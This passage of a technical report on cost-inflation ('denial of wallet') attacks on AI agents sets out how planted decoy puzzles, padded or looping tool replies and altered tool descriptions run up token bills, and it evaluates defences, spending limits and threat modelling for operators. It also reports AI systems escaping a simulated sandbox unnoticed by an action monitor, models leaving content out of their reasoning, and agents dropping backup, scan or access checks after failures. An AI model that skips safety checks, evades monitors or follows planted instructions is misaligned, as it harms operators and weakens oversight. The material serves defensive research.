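Even here, the separation lets the operator use a cheaper model for the risky reading. At the output prices quoted earlier, 7,000 extra reasoning tokens cost 35 cents with GPT-6 Astra and about a third of a cent with GPT-6 Luna. A model that doesn't generate reasoning tokens might avoid most of the extra work.

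The objection is weaker for long agent sessions. CaMeL's planner never receives the tool replies, so they can't cause it to make another call. They also don't accumulate in its input, which removes the repeated charges behind the largest multiples. In the 20-call example, tool replies made up 950,000 tokens of the ordinary agent's input, while a quarantined model that read each of the 19 replies once would process 95,000.

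The saving depends on the plan, because an attacker can still determine the number of steps if the plan is to keep fetching pages until none are left or to summarise every result. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, recommend a limit on loops whose length depends on confidential data, because the number of repetitions could reveal the data. Applying the same kind of limit to loops that depend on external content would contain the cost.

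CaMeL is also slower and more expensive in normal use. Tallam and Miller write that it "effectively doubles" the number of model calls, and that a task such as reading ten emails could take more than ten seconds. These are estimates based on GPT-4's response times, not measurements. Tallam and Miller suggest replacing the quarantined model with an ordinary parser when a reply has a fixed format. This would also help against cost attacks, since a parser can't be made to work through a puzzle.

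Adopting the design takes considerable work because, as Kashyap and colleagues note, an existing agent would need a new system for planning and carrying out its tool calls. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completes only 67 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, partly because its strict rules treat all untrusted data as equally risky. The AgentDojo results concern hijacked tasks, so the cost savings described here are inferred from the design and have not been tested under a slowdown attack.

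Other defences check actions as the agent takes them. MELON, as described in *CausalArmor*, compares what the agent decides to do with what it would do without the user's request. If the action is the same either way, the planted text is probably responsible. This comparison requires extra computation, and it can't detect a decoy problem that leads to no unusual action.

Argus, built by Kashyap and colleagues, monitors the requests an agent's programs make to the operating system, such as opening a file or contacting a server. It blocked 74.1 percent of attacks on average across four models, and the agents still completed at least 96.8 percent of harmless tasks. It could stop an agent from running a planted command that uses up the machine's resources. But a model that reasons for 20,000 tokens on a provider's servers makes no unusual request to the operating system on the operator's machine.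 When Argus blocks an action, it also tells the agent to make a new plan, which requires another paid model call. A limit on retries keeps this from continuing forever, but an attacker who triggers enough blocks to reach it could end the session.

### Reading the model's reasoning

A model that solves a decoy problem usually writes out the solution in its reasoning. When Kumar and colleagues asked a coding agent for a blackjack game, its reasoning took 215 tokens with harmless files and 9,693 with a planted puzzle, where it plainly worked through a Markov decision process. They suggest that a small model or a few simple rules could detect such reasoning, but they have not tested this.

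A monitor can limit the loss on a call only if it reads the reasoning as the model generates it and stops the model partway. If it reads the reasoning afterwards, the money for that call is already spent. A late alarm is still useful for agents, because the host can remove the page before it adds to the cost of later calls.

But many operators can't see the full reasoning, and a summary may omit the puzzle. The model provider could run a monitor on the hidden text, but the provider knows less than the operator about what the application is supposed to do. Operators who run open models on their own machines can read the full reasoning.

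Recent work suggests that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests powerful models before release, reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best.

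AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) likewise concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

These trends are less of a problem for detecting slowdown attacks than for detecting a model that hides its intentions. The harm in a slowdown attack comes from the extra tokens, so a model that solved the decoy puzzle without writing anything down would add little to the bill. Planted text might get a model to write about the puzzle cryptically or not mention it, but the token count would still rise. The operator would know that the reasoning had grown longer but might not know why.

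Monitoring only a model's actions is a poor substitute. In another AISI test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. This excludes the 64 percent of trials in which the model refused to try, and the model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. A chatbot that solves a hidden puzzle before answering a question is even harder for such a monitor to catch, because it may take no action.

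An operator with access to the reasoning could have a monitor read it only when its token count is far higher than usual for that kind of question. Reading 7,000 tokens of reasoning with GPT-6 Luna would cost less than a tenth of a cent, and the monitor could compare the reasoning with the user's question to tell a hard problem from a planted one. The monitor should treat the reasoning as untrusted too, since it can repeat planted instructions, and planted text has already fooled one filter and greatly slowed guardrails.

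## Which spending limits work, and what do they break?

A spending limit takes effect at a fixed point, whether or not anyone has recognised an attack. For the same reason, it also stops legitimate work that happens to be expensive. Operators can set limits at several levels:

| Limit | Where it applies | What it contains | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per call | Setting in the request to the model | One very long generation, such as the solution to a decoy problem | Repeated calls and long inputs |
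| Reasoning effort | Setting in the request to the model | Some of the extra reasoning | Hard decoy problems, since the setting has no fixed maximum |
| Length of a tool reply | Application, before it adds the reply to the conversation | Padding | Short replies that lead to more calls |
| Steps or tool calls | The agent's loop | Loops and endless pages of results | A few very expensive calls |
| Time | The agent's loop, tool connections and guardrail | Stalls and slow checks | Costly work that finishes quickly |
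| Money per session | Application, or a gateway between it and the model | The total for one task | Many affected sessions |
| Money per month | The model provider's account settings | The total bill from that provider | Losses below the limit, and services bought elsewhere |

### Why a cap on each call does not cap the session

Suppose an operator caps GPT-6 Astra at 5,000 output tokens per call, so the output of one call costs at most 25 cents. In the earlier 20-call session with 5,000-token tool replies, the output could still cost $5. The input could add $9.90 without caching, because the cap doesn't shorten the tool replies that the application resends with every call.

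The same problem arises if an agent can start other tasks. In the $78,000 accident described earlier, the average task cost about $94, so a $100 limit per task might have saved little. A session budget has to cover retries and every task the agent starts. A time limit is no substitute, since the agent that ran up a $50,000 bill took less than an hour.

### Do account limits stop spending or only send alerts?

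OpenAI offers both spending alerts and hard limits. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, an alert sends a notification while requests continue, and a hard limit, which the operator has to switch on, makes requests fail once the month's spending reaches the chosen amount. The bill can slightly exceed the limit because enforcement takes a little time. Older advice about hard limits may be out of date. An undated thread on OpenAI's forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, describes a monthly budget that triggered alerts but never stopped requests.

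Anthropic's spending limits stop requests. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard tiers, and customers can set lower ones. Once an organisation reaches its tier's cap, its requests fail until the next month unless Anthropic raises the cap. Customers with individually arranged terms have no monthly cap. Customers can also limit spending in a workspace, a subdivision of the account, but a limit on the default workspace may miss some usage that the organisation-wide limit covers, including sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents.

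A Mistral workspace has no monthly spending cap unless an administrator sets one. Mistral's *Manage Workspace usage and limits* warns that reaching the cap suspends access until the next month or until an administrator raises the cap.

Providers also limit tokens per minute, but these limits still allow a lot of spending. The lowest standard limit for Claude Fable 5.2 is 100,000 output tokens a minute, which cost $4. At that rate, output alone would use up a $500 monthly cap in just over two hours. Anthropic charges for input read from the cache but doesn't count it towards the per-minute limit, so the limit does little to reduce spending by an agent that keeps resending a long conversation. Anthropic may also reject requests after a sharp rise in an organisation's usage, so an attack that suddenly lengthens many answers could cause errors for users whose questions didn't involve the planted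 content.

A monthly cap can miss a small attack and turn a larger one into an outage. In the earlier worked case, an operator normally spends $2,100 a day, or $63,000 in a 30-day month. Suppose it sets a hard cap 5 percent higher, at $66,150. If 1 percent of requests include the planted text, the month's bill rises to $63,915 and the cap never takes effect. If 10 percent do, the operator reaches the cap halfway through day 28 and has no service for the last two and a half days.

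Narrower limits contain the damage better. When one OpenAI project reaches its limit, the operator's other projects keep running, but reaching the organisation's limit blocks them all. Operators can also set limits in their own gateway, a program that all requests to the model pass through. One example from Anthropic limits every developer to $500 a month and each contractor to $100 a day. A daily limit also shortens any outage it causes, because it resets the next day.

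### Too tight or too loose

A per-session budget involves the same choice. Let *c* be the normal cost of a session, *a* the cost that an attack adds and *B* the budget. If *c* + *a* is at most *B*, the user gets an answer and the operator loses *a*. If *c* + *a* exceeds *B*, the operator pays about *B* and the user gets no answer.

Suppose a session normally costs 50 cents and the budget is 75 cents. An attacker who adds 20 cents to each of 1,000 sessions a day costs the operator $200 a day, but every task can still finish. If the attacker adds 30 cents instead, the sessions exceed the budget. The operator pays about 75 cents for each, and 1,000 users a day get no result.

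An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to guess the budget, but one who doesn't care which harm results doesn't need to know it. Operators can't close the gap by setting *B* just above *c*, because normal runs of the same coding task can differ in cost by a factor of two.

### Four limits in the host

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues put four limits in the host, which checks them before each further call. The researchers tested three presets:

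| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens in one call | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Input tokens in the session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Growth in input from one call to the next | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Consecutive turns with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls in the session | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Cost of the session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The growth limit also compares each increase with the session's first input. If *p*₁ is the number of tokens in the first input and Δ*p* is the latest increase, the moderate preset stops the session when

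Δ*p* > 10,000, or when Δ*p* > 3*p*₁ and Δ*p* > 2,000.

The last condition keeps a session with a very short first input from stopping over a trivial increase.

To test the limits, the researchers replayed the token counts from 41 recorded attacks and noted when each limit would have triggered. All three presets stopped all 41 attacks. The growth check usually triggered first. When the researchers removed it, the other limits stopped five of the six types of attack two to four turns later and let through 4.2 to 14.7 times as much of the cost.

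A much simpler rule also worked. A ceiling of 20,000 input tokens stopped examples of all six attacks and raised no false alarms in 1,050 harmless runs. However, it acted late, letting through an average of 26.1 percent of an attack's cost, compared with 5.1 percent for a slightly adjusted version of the growth check. An operator without time to build a growth check could start with a token ceiling.

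### What a replay cannot show

The six recorded attacks followed fixed patterns, so their replies didn't change to stay below a limit. A live attacker who controls a tool can see when an agent stops sending requests and try smaller replies next time.

Zhang and colleagues partly address this with seven artificial traces, most of them built to avoid the growth check. In one, the input grew by 9,999 tokens per turn, just under the moderate limit. The cap on the input to one call stopped it on the third turn, after it had cost 10.3 cents. The highest cost in any trace was 10.5 cents, slightly over the 10-cent limit because the host learns the cost of a call only after paying for it. These traces show how one limit can stop a trace that another misses, but the researchers wrote them in advance too.

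The 41-out-of-41 result is also weak evidence about repeated attacks. A cost limit will stop any session that lasts long enough, but the next user's request opens a new session with a new budget. If planted content affected 1,000 sessions a day, a 10-cent limit would hold the daily total to roughly $100, compared with $820 at the average cost of the paper's attacked sessions. Many of those 1,000 users might still get no result, which a replay can't measure.

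Live tests confirmed that the checks run before the next paid call. The checks stopped 23 of 25 attacked sessions, and a provider's limit on request size stopped the other two. In a separate setup using MCP, the host blocked all ten attacks and completed all 20 harmless tasks, but those tasks had only four steps.

### Harmless work that hits the limits

The moderate preset did much worse on longer tasks, interrupting all 60 harmless workflows of 8 to 12 steps at the sixth turn. It would also stop the agent in the earlier example, which reads 19 long pages, because its fifth call already has 22,000 input tokens. The growth check alone raised only two false alarms in 1,050 harmless runs, so the fixed limit on steps caused most of the false alarms.

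Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the step limit to account for how fast the conversation was growing. The new version still stopped all 41 recorded attacks and no longer interrupted any of the 60 workflows, whereas the 10-cent cost limit interrupted seven.

They then tried releasing more money as a task progressed. The budget started at 10 cents and rose to 13 and then 16 cents as the host verified certain milestones. The agent could not unlock money by reporting its own progress. Of 24 harmless tasks, 22 succeeded under this scheme, compared with 13 under a fixed 10-cent budget. The fixed budget interrupted nine tasks, each of which had reached nine of its ten milestones.

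With no attacker present, the average session cost 11.3 cents with the growing budget and 9.9 cents with the tighter, fixed one. But counting the money spent on failed tasks, each success cost about 12.3 cents with the growing budget and 18.3 cents with the fixed one.

The experiment doesn't show that checking milestones helped, because the growing budget was also larger. Caching may also have affected the results, since eight of the nine interruptions happened when the fixed-budget run came first, before the provider had cached much of the text. Caching lowers the price of repeated input but doesn't limit the number of calls, so the same dollar budget can allow more work in one run than in another.

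### Shortening the history

An operator can also reduce the cost of each call so that a legitimate task fits within its budget. In the comparison of history policies described earlier, agents completed 10 or 11 of the 12 tasks that needed earlier records when the host replaced older tool replies with short summaries, but only 2 when it deleted them.

On those tasks, keeping the full history cost 29 to 33 percent more than compressing it. In the small test with 400-token padding, removing the padding before the next call brought the final input to within eight tokens of the final input in a harmless session.

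Compression doesn't shorten the model's output or stop a tool from returning another page, so Zhang and colleagues combine it with the four limits.

### How common are such safeguards?

Zhang and colleagues also checked public code for MCP servers and connection software. They chose 100 repositories at random, of which 95 were still public. They searched all the code for safeguards, and two of the researchers reviewed the matches. Of the 95 repositories, 17 (17.9 percent) had a verified limit of at least one of the four types. Only one repository limited cost, and none had all four types.

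An earlier scan of 3,830 repositories found safeguards in only 1.9 percent, but it covered just a few files from each and missed 16 of the 17 repositories where the full audit found safeguards. The audit may overcount, because it included ordinary rate limits, which don't control how much text the host retains.

The audit covers servers rather than hosts, so it doesn't show how well operators protect themselves. A server can shorten its replies, but only the host has access to the whole conversation and the bill. When the researchers reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's Python SDK, they closed the report and said that the host is responsible for limiting what goes back into the model's input. Operators should therefore assume that a tool has no useful spending limit and set one themselves.

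### A budget for each step

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a more elaborate system. The host divides a task into fixed steps before the agent starts. For an exchange of goods, the steps might be to identify the customer, check the order and record the exchange. The host confirms each step in the business's own database instead of relying on the agent's report, then passes only a short record of facts to the next step.

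Each step receives one budget, and retrying or replanning doesn't renew it. The budget is

*B* = 1.02 × max(*Y*, *q*₁),

where *Y* is a high estimate of the tokens the step needs, based on harmless runs, and *q*₁ is the most that its first call could use. The factor of 1.02 adds a 2 percent margin.

Before each call, a gateway reserves enough tokens for the input and the longest output the model may generate, then returns the unused tokens afterwards. If the remaining budget is too small, the gateway doesn't make the call. The session therefore can't exceed its total, whereas the cost limit in *Persistent Billable State* can overshoot by one call. However, reserving the maximum can block calls that would have fit the budget. One of the two models had an output limit of 16,000 tokens, so each call needed at least that many left in the budget, even if the model was going to write only a few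 hundred.

The system reserves 10 percent of the total budget for recovery. When a step runs out of tokens or behaves abnormally, the host freezes it, removes suspect text and rebuilds the conversation from verified facts. The agent can then use the reserved budget to retry up to three times per task.

The tests covered 127 tasks, most of them in customer service, run on Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The comparison agent used the same division into steps but lacked the new controls. On harmless tasks, the controls raised overall token use by 0.2 percent with Qwen and lowered it by 1.4 percent with DeepSeek. Success stayed at 76 percent with Qwen and rose from 83 to 86 percent with DeepSeek. With Qwen, however, telecom tasks used 9.1 percent more tokens, and success on retail tasks fell by five points. The token counts exclude the harmless runs needed to set the budgets.

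At the highest intensity of each attack, the results for Qwen were:

| Attack | Tokens without the controls | Tokens with the controls | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four added messages of 128 KiB each | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| 512 KiB of repetitive text in one tool reply | 912,800 | About 211,000 | −3 points |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

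The controls worked best against a single huge reply, which a simple limit on reply length might also have stopped. Against repeated padding, they reduced token use by 22.5 percent, but the task success rate fell from 57 to 43 percent. The number of tokens used per successful task therefore rose slightly, from about 482,000 to 495,000.

The padding test is also less realistic than the others, because the researchers added the text as a separate message labelled as coming from the user. An attacker who controls only a tool's replies normally couldn't do that.

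Averaged over the intensity levels, recovery raised success from 21 to 58 percent for the first attack, from 23 to 64 percent for the second, and from 31 to 55 percent for the third. Chen and colleagues found that recovery used less than 40 percent of the tokens set aside for it. An operator that sets strict budgets should therefore keep part of the budget in reserve for a clean second attempt.

This design suits tasks whose steps are known in advance and whose results the host can check in a database. A coding or research agent often discovers the steps as it works, so its operator would need broader budgets. The attacks also followed fixed scripts and did not adapt to the controls.

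### Setting effort before reading the page

For a chatbot that answers in one call, the operator can decide how much reasoning to pay for from the user's question alone. A small model or a few rules could set low reasoning effort and a low output limit for a question about opening hours, and raise both for a request to compare two contracts. The application should choose these settings before it fetches any external content, because planted text could otherwise make an easy question look difficult.

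Lowering the reasoning effort isn't enough to limit spending. In the OverThink test on o1, the planted passage still added about 4,600 reasoning tokens at the low setting. A ceiling on output tokens caps the loss. With a ceiling of 2,000 output tokens on GPT-6 Astra, an attack could raise the total cost of the museum question from about 10 cents to 14 cents at most, but the user might get no answer. The application could then try another source or a model without reasoning.

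A question's wording doesn't always show how hard the task is. "Is this clause enforceable?" is short, but answering it may take a lot of thought. A low ceiling would cut off the answers to some legitimate questions like this one. The method also does nothing against a user who deliberately asks expensive questions.

### Detecting unusual use and isolating the source

Anomaly detection compares a session with similar ones instead of applying the same fixed limit to all sessions. Chen and colleagues' gateway uses fixed rules, with no additional model, to detect identical calls, repeated errors and long periods without verified progress. Lack of progress is a useful sign when a task should change a database, but a research agent may read for a long time without changing anything.

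An operator can compare the number of reasoning tokens used for each answer with the usual number for that type of question. OverThink increased GPT-5's reasoning sixfold on FreshQA, so an alert at three times the normal level would catch a typical case. It would also flag some hard questions, and an attacker could stay just below the threshold. Investigating or switching to a cheaper model is therefore a better response to an alert than refusing to answer.

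Once several expensive requests have used the same source, the operator can quarantine that source, which means the application stops using it until someone checks it. In the earlier boot review example, quarantining the review after the tenth expensive question would have limited the retailer's loss to about $10 instead of $500.

Attackers can use quarantine to deny service. Someone could post a comment on a competitor's page that is expensive for applications to process, causing them to ignore the whole page. Where possible, the operator should remove only the suspicious passage. The operator should also have a replacement ready before blocking a tool that many tasks depend on.

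### What agents do after something fails

An agent that can't complete a step may look for another way to finish its task. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when that step is a safety measure. The tasks required an agent to back up a file before changing it, scan a document before uploading it, or check access rights before querying a database. The researchers made some of these protective services fail.

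Across seven models, agents dropped the protection after a failure in 41 of 249 runs with targeted faults and 9 of 247 with random ones. They still completed the task in 39 of those 50 runs, so a test that checked only the final result would have counted those 39 as successes. Some models skipped the protection even when nothing failed, and it was missing in about a third of the fault-free runs.

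DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the protection in 7 of 36 runs when the service could fail once and in 20 of 36 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such trend. Clear error messages didn't reliably help.

Ma and colleagues tested failed services, not exhausted budgets, but an agent that runs out of money for a scan faces a similar choice. The paper also suggests that an attacker could make a scanner fail by using up an allowance that the scanner shares with other applications. Cost limits could therefore weaken security as well as interrupt work.

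The remedy was for the host to enforce the protection. In a separate experiment, the researchers recorded 97 cases of lost protection without enforcement and none with it. But blocking unsafe actions left many tasks unfinished. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini safely completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 when the host also suggested safe alternatives. With those suggestions, DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35.

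Operators can apply the same approach to budgets by reserving a separate allowance for safety checks that the agent's other work can't use. If that allowance also runs out, the host should block the actions that need a check and let the agent return what it has finished so far.

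## How should an operator write these attacks into a threat model?

An operator can start from the lists of attacks on AI systems that several organisations publish. Some of these lists now cover attacks on an operator's budget, but they mostly treat planted text and excessive cost as separate problems.

### OWASP's two lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks the ten most serious risks to LLM applications. In the edition OWASP (2026) released in August, prompt injection stayed first, and Unbounded Consumption, which covers denial of wallet, rose from tenth to sixth.

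Earlier editions of the OWASP LLM Top 10 relied on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project's leaders told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that they didn't want one noisy year of data to override the vote.

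Prompt injection would not make the top ten on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams fight injection hard, so few clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count could also be low because attacks are rare or because victims don't report them. For example, an operator with an unexplained rise in spending has little to submit to a vulnerability database.

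The rise of Unbounded Consumption in the ranking is also weak evidence about planted text, because stolen credentials count towards the same rank. The 2026 entry covers high costs caused by "crafted prompts, stolen credentials, or manipulated workflows".

OWASP first published a separate list for agents in December 2025. None of its ten entry names, as given by the AI testing company Giskard (2025), refers to cost or consumption. "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" could include a service that gets an agent to call it repeatedly, but Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes that entry in terms of stolen data, unsafe operations, altered outputs and hijacked workflows. However, the 2026 entry on Unbounded Consumption refers readers to the agent list.

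### NIST and MITRE

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats loss of availability as one goal an attacker can pursue through indirect prompt injection. This links the entry route to the harm, but an attack that only raises the operator's bill fits the availability category poorly because the service stays available.

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, lists Cost Harvesting in *ATLAS* (2026), its catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. In March 2026, MITRE added three narrower techniques to this entry: sending too many queries, sending expensive queries, and Agentic Resource Consumption. In the last of these, an attacker uses prompt injection or poisoned tool data to make an agent waste money on tool calls or on tasks it delegates to itself.

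MITRE rates all three as "Feasible" and prompt injection as a whole as "Realized". The "Feasible" rating fits the lack of confirmed losses from planted content.

The catalogue still has gaps. MITRE applies *Agentic Resource Consumption* only to agents, so a decoy problem that lengthens one chatbot answer doesn't fit it well. The entry on indirect injection lists gaining a foothold in the system and targeting its user as aims, but not harming the operator. *Cost Harvesting* describes pushing a service "beyond normal operating capacity", but planted text can add a few cents to each request for months without approaching that capacity.

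### Do separate entries hide attacks that are both?

One way to check is to apply the advice in each entry to the earlier boot review, which added 20,000 reasoning tokens to the answers of 500 shoppers. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes attackers who send the expensive requests themselves. Some of its advice works anyway:

| Advice on consumption | Effect on the boot review |
|---|---|
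| Limit the size of inputs | None, because a short review can cause long reasoning |
| Limit requests from each source | None, because every shopper asks one question |
| Limit resources per user or request | Reduces the loss on each answer |
| Set timeouts | Reduces the loss, but may leave the shopper without an answer |
| Monitor for unusual use | Reveals the extra tokens, and reveals the review only if the operator records which pages each request used |

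OWASP's main advice on injection is to assume that an attacker will eventually fool the model, and to restrict what the model can do and where its output can go. These restrictions protect customer records, but they don't stop an attacker from making the model reason at length, because reasoning requires no permission.

A team that works through both entries would therefore limit the loss but might never look for its source. The risk is greater if the security team handles injection and the finance or infrastructure team handles spending. This is only a paper exercise, and real teams may notice the connection. The 2026 edition also makes it easier to notice because, according to Invicti, the entry now recommends token-based cost controls, spending caps and automatic cut-offs for agents.

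Engineers can also use an older category from MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses. The category covers any product that lets an attacker cause excessive resource use without doing equivalent work. MITRE defines it by this imbalance, so it applies whether the attacker sends a request or edits a page.

A threat model can avoid the split by giving each attack one row that covers it from where the text enters to who bears the loss.

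### A worked example: the retailer's support agent

Suppose the boot retailer runs a support agent that handles 20,000 conversations a day. The agent reads the shop's product pages and some manufacturers' websites, and calls one outside service, which tracks parcels. The retailer uses GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The traffic and token counts are assumptions, and the costs leave out caching.

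A typical conversation takes three model calls. The first has 3,000 input tokens, the second adds a 2,500-token page, and the third adds a 500-token tracking reply. Input across the three calls totals 14,500 tokens. With 500 output tokens per call, the conversation costs 4.4 cents, and the agent costs $880 a day.

The first step is to list what an attack could damage and who would bear the loss:

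| Asset | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| Money for tokens and tracking fees | The retailer |
| Token allowance per minute | The retailer's other applications on the same account, and their users |
| Correct answers without a long wait | Customers |
| Time of the staff who take over failed conversations | The retailer |

Staff time belongs on the list because it can cost more than the tokens. If an employee earning $30 an hour spends six minutes on a failed conversation, that costs $3, or 68 times as much as a normal conversation with the agent. *ATLAS* includes a related attack in which someone floods an agent with events that a person has to review.

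The second step is to list each place where an outsider can write:

| Entry point | Attacker and access | Amplifying step | Sign | Control | Test before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | Anyone who can open a chat | Long reasoning or many calls | High use by one account | Limits per account | Send expensive questions from one test account |
| Product review | Anyone who can post a review | Long reasoning | Expensive answers that share a product page | Leave out reviews unless the question needs them; output ceiling | Add a decoy problem to a review on a test copy of the shop |
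| Manufacturer's page | The site's owner, or someone who breaks into the site | Long input, long reasoning or a refusal | Long downloads, or missing answers that share a site | List of approved sites; limit on page length | Serve an oversized page and one that causes a refusal |
| Tracking reply | The tracking company, an intruder, or a sender who can write delivery notes | Padding that stays in the conversation, and repeated calls | Input that grows quickly from call to call | Program that keeps only the status and date; call limit | Use a stand-in service that sends long replies and never gives a final status |
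| Tracking tool's description | The tracking company or an intruder | Extra text in every call, or instructions to make more calls | A larger first input after an update | Approved copy of the description; review of every change | Change the description and check that the agent rejects it |

An attack in the customer's own message is direct injection, but it belongs in the table because the operator will see the same rise in tokens. Per-account limits work here but can backfire in the other rows, where the attack would use up the allowance of an innocent customer who asked about the affected boots.

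**Product review.** A reviewer needs the least access of any indirect attacker. The retailer has the most control over this channel because it can delete the review. Leaving reviews out of the model's input makes each request cheaper, even when nobody is attacking.

The retailer can't edit the manufacturer's page, so its remedy is to stop fetching the page. The page's owner may also object to AI readers and have no interest in the retailer. A limit of 5,000 tokens per fetched page would leave room for a page twice the average length.

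**Tracking reply.** MITRE distinguishes between a malicious tool and a legitimate tool that passes on someone else's malicious text. The retailer would replace a malicious tracking company, but would only need to discard the delivery notes field if a sender had misused it. A program that keeps only the status and date removes padding from either source. The retailer still needs the call limit, because a service can send a very short reply that the status is not ready, which could lead the model to call again.

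**Tool description.** The host may include the descriptions of all connected tools in the model's input, so the tracking service's description can affect the agent even if the agent never calls the service. *ATLAS* also describes suppliers who publish a harmless component and add malicious content after people have adopted it, which a check at installation would miss.

### Which row should come first?

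An operator can use the loss formula from the section on money to rank the rows. If 2 percent of conversations use the page with the planted review, and each generates 3,050 extra reasoning tokens (the average increase for GPT-5 in the OverThink test), the retailer loses about $12 a day.

Suppose 30 percent of conversations include a parcel lookup, and the tracking service stretches each of these conversations to 20 calls with replies of 5,000 tokens. Each one then uses 1.01 million input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, which cost $2.12. The 6,000 affected conversations add about $12,500 a day, a thousand times the loss from the review.

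The retailer should start with the tracking service because its controls are easy to add, even though an attack through it is probably much less likely than one through a review. Far more people can post a review than can control the service. If the program cuts each tool reply to 100 tokens and the agent stops after eight calls, the conversation costs about 9 cents, and the daily loss falls to about $300.

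### Setting the budget and the fallback

A conversation can stay within the limits on single items and still cost far more than normal. Eight calls with 5,000-token pages and 5,000 output tokens each would cost about 73 cents, more than 16 times the normal amount. The retailer therefore also needs a budget for the whole conversation, and 20 cents might be a reasonable starting point. It should check that figure against harmless conversations, especially the longest ones.

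What happens after the budget runs out matters just as much. If the agent hands every stopped conversation to an employee, each one costs 20 cents for tokens and $3 for staff time. That is more than the $2.12 the retailer would have paid with no limit, assuming the unlimited conversation ended with an answer. The agent should first try again without the outside text, with a small separate budget, and involve an employee only if that fails too.

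### Running the tests

The tests need a baseline, so the retailer can run the same ordinary questions on clean content and on the test content, several times each because costs vary between runs. For every conversation, it should record the total cost, the waiting time, whether the answer was correct and whether a limit stopped the work.

The retailer could release the agent if no test conversation costs more than 20 cents, nearly all the harmless ones finish, and the fallback answers most of those that are stopped. It should also give the usage records to an engineer who doesn't know where the test text is. If the engineer can't find the page or tool behind the extra cost, the records are missing something the retailer would need during an attack.

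A new model can respond differently to the same text, so the retailer should repeat the tests whenever it changes models. It should also repeat them when it connects a new tool or lets the agent read another kind of page.

### If customers pay, or the retailer hosts the model

Suppose the retailer instead offers a shopping assistant that runs on each customer's own account with a model provider. Or suppose it keeps the support agent but runs an open model on its own hardware. The entry points stay the same, but other parts of the threat model change:

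| Part | Retailer pays for tokens | Customers pay for tokens | Retailer hosts the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main asset | The retailer's money | Customers' money and trust | Computing capacity |
| Clearest sign | Cost per conversation | Cost per customer, compared across customers | Queue length, memory use and waiting time |
| Main control | Budget per conversation | Budget that the customer sets and can see | Limits on output length and on simultaneous requests |
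| Additional test | Whether the budget stops the next call | Whether the customer gets a warning before paying more | Whether other users can still get answers at the busiest hour |

A customer who pays for the tokens is also the operator, but the retailer still designs the assistant and decides which pages it reads. The retailer has less reason to limit token use because it no longer pays for the tokens. Customers would also struggle to detect an attack, because an extra 3 cents on one person's bill is easy to miss and the pattern appears only when someone compares many customers who asked about the same product. The retailer could make that comparison if the assistant reported token counts and sources to it, though customers should have to agree to this reporting.

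If the retailer hosts the model, the threat model should rank attacks by their effect at peak load. A decoy problem on a popular product page may move up the ranking, because many shoppers are likely to open that page at once.

If the retailer rents its hardware, an attack can raise its bill instead of causing delays, because, as MITRE points out, the attack may cause the service to add machines automatically. The retailer should limit how many machines the system can add and decide which requests will wait when it reaches that limit.

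### Who bears the loss under a contract?

The OWASP and MITRE entries describe attacks and controls but don't assign the loss to anyone. A model provider bills for the tokens it processes, and its computers do the same work for a puzzle planted by an attacker as for a hard question. The operator should expect to pay unless the contract provides otherwise.

Providers may reduce a bill, as Amazon did after the network-scanning accident, but that case involved no attacker, and an operator can't count on a reduction. It is safer to agree with the provider in advance on a hard spending limit and on who pays for requests it processes after the account reaches that limit.

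The retailer has more to negotiate with the tracking company. Their contract could set a maximum reply length, require notice before any change to the tool's description, and make the company pay for model use caused by altered replies. The payment term should apply whether the company's staff or an intruder altered the reply, since the retailer can't tell from a reply who wrote it. Both sides would also need to keep copies of the replies, or neither could prove what the service sent.

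If the attack comes from a planted review, the retailer may have only an anonymous reviewer to recover its losses from. It could pass this risk to a software firm by renting the agent at a fixed price per conversation. The contract should then also guarantee a minimum share of answered questions, because the firm could otherwise protect its margin by setting the agent's budget so low that customers get no answer.
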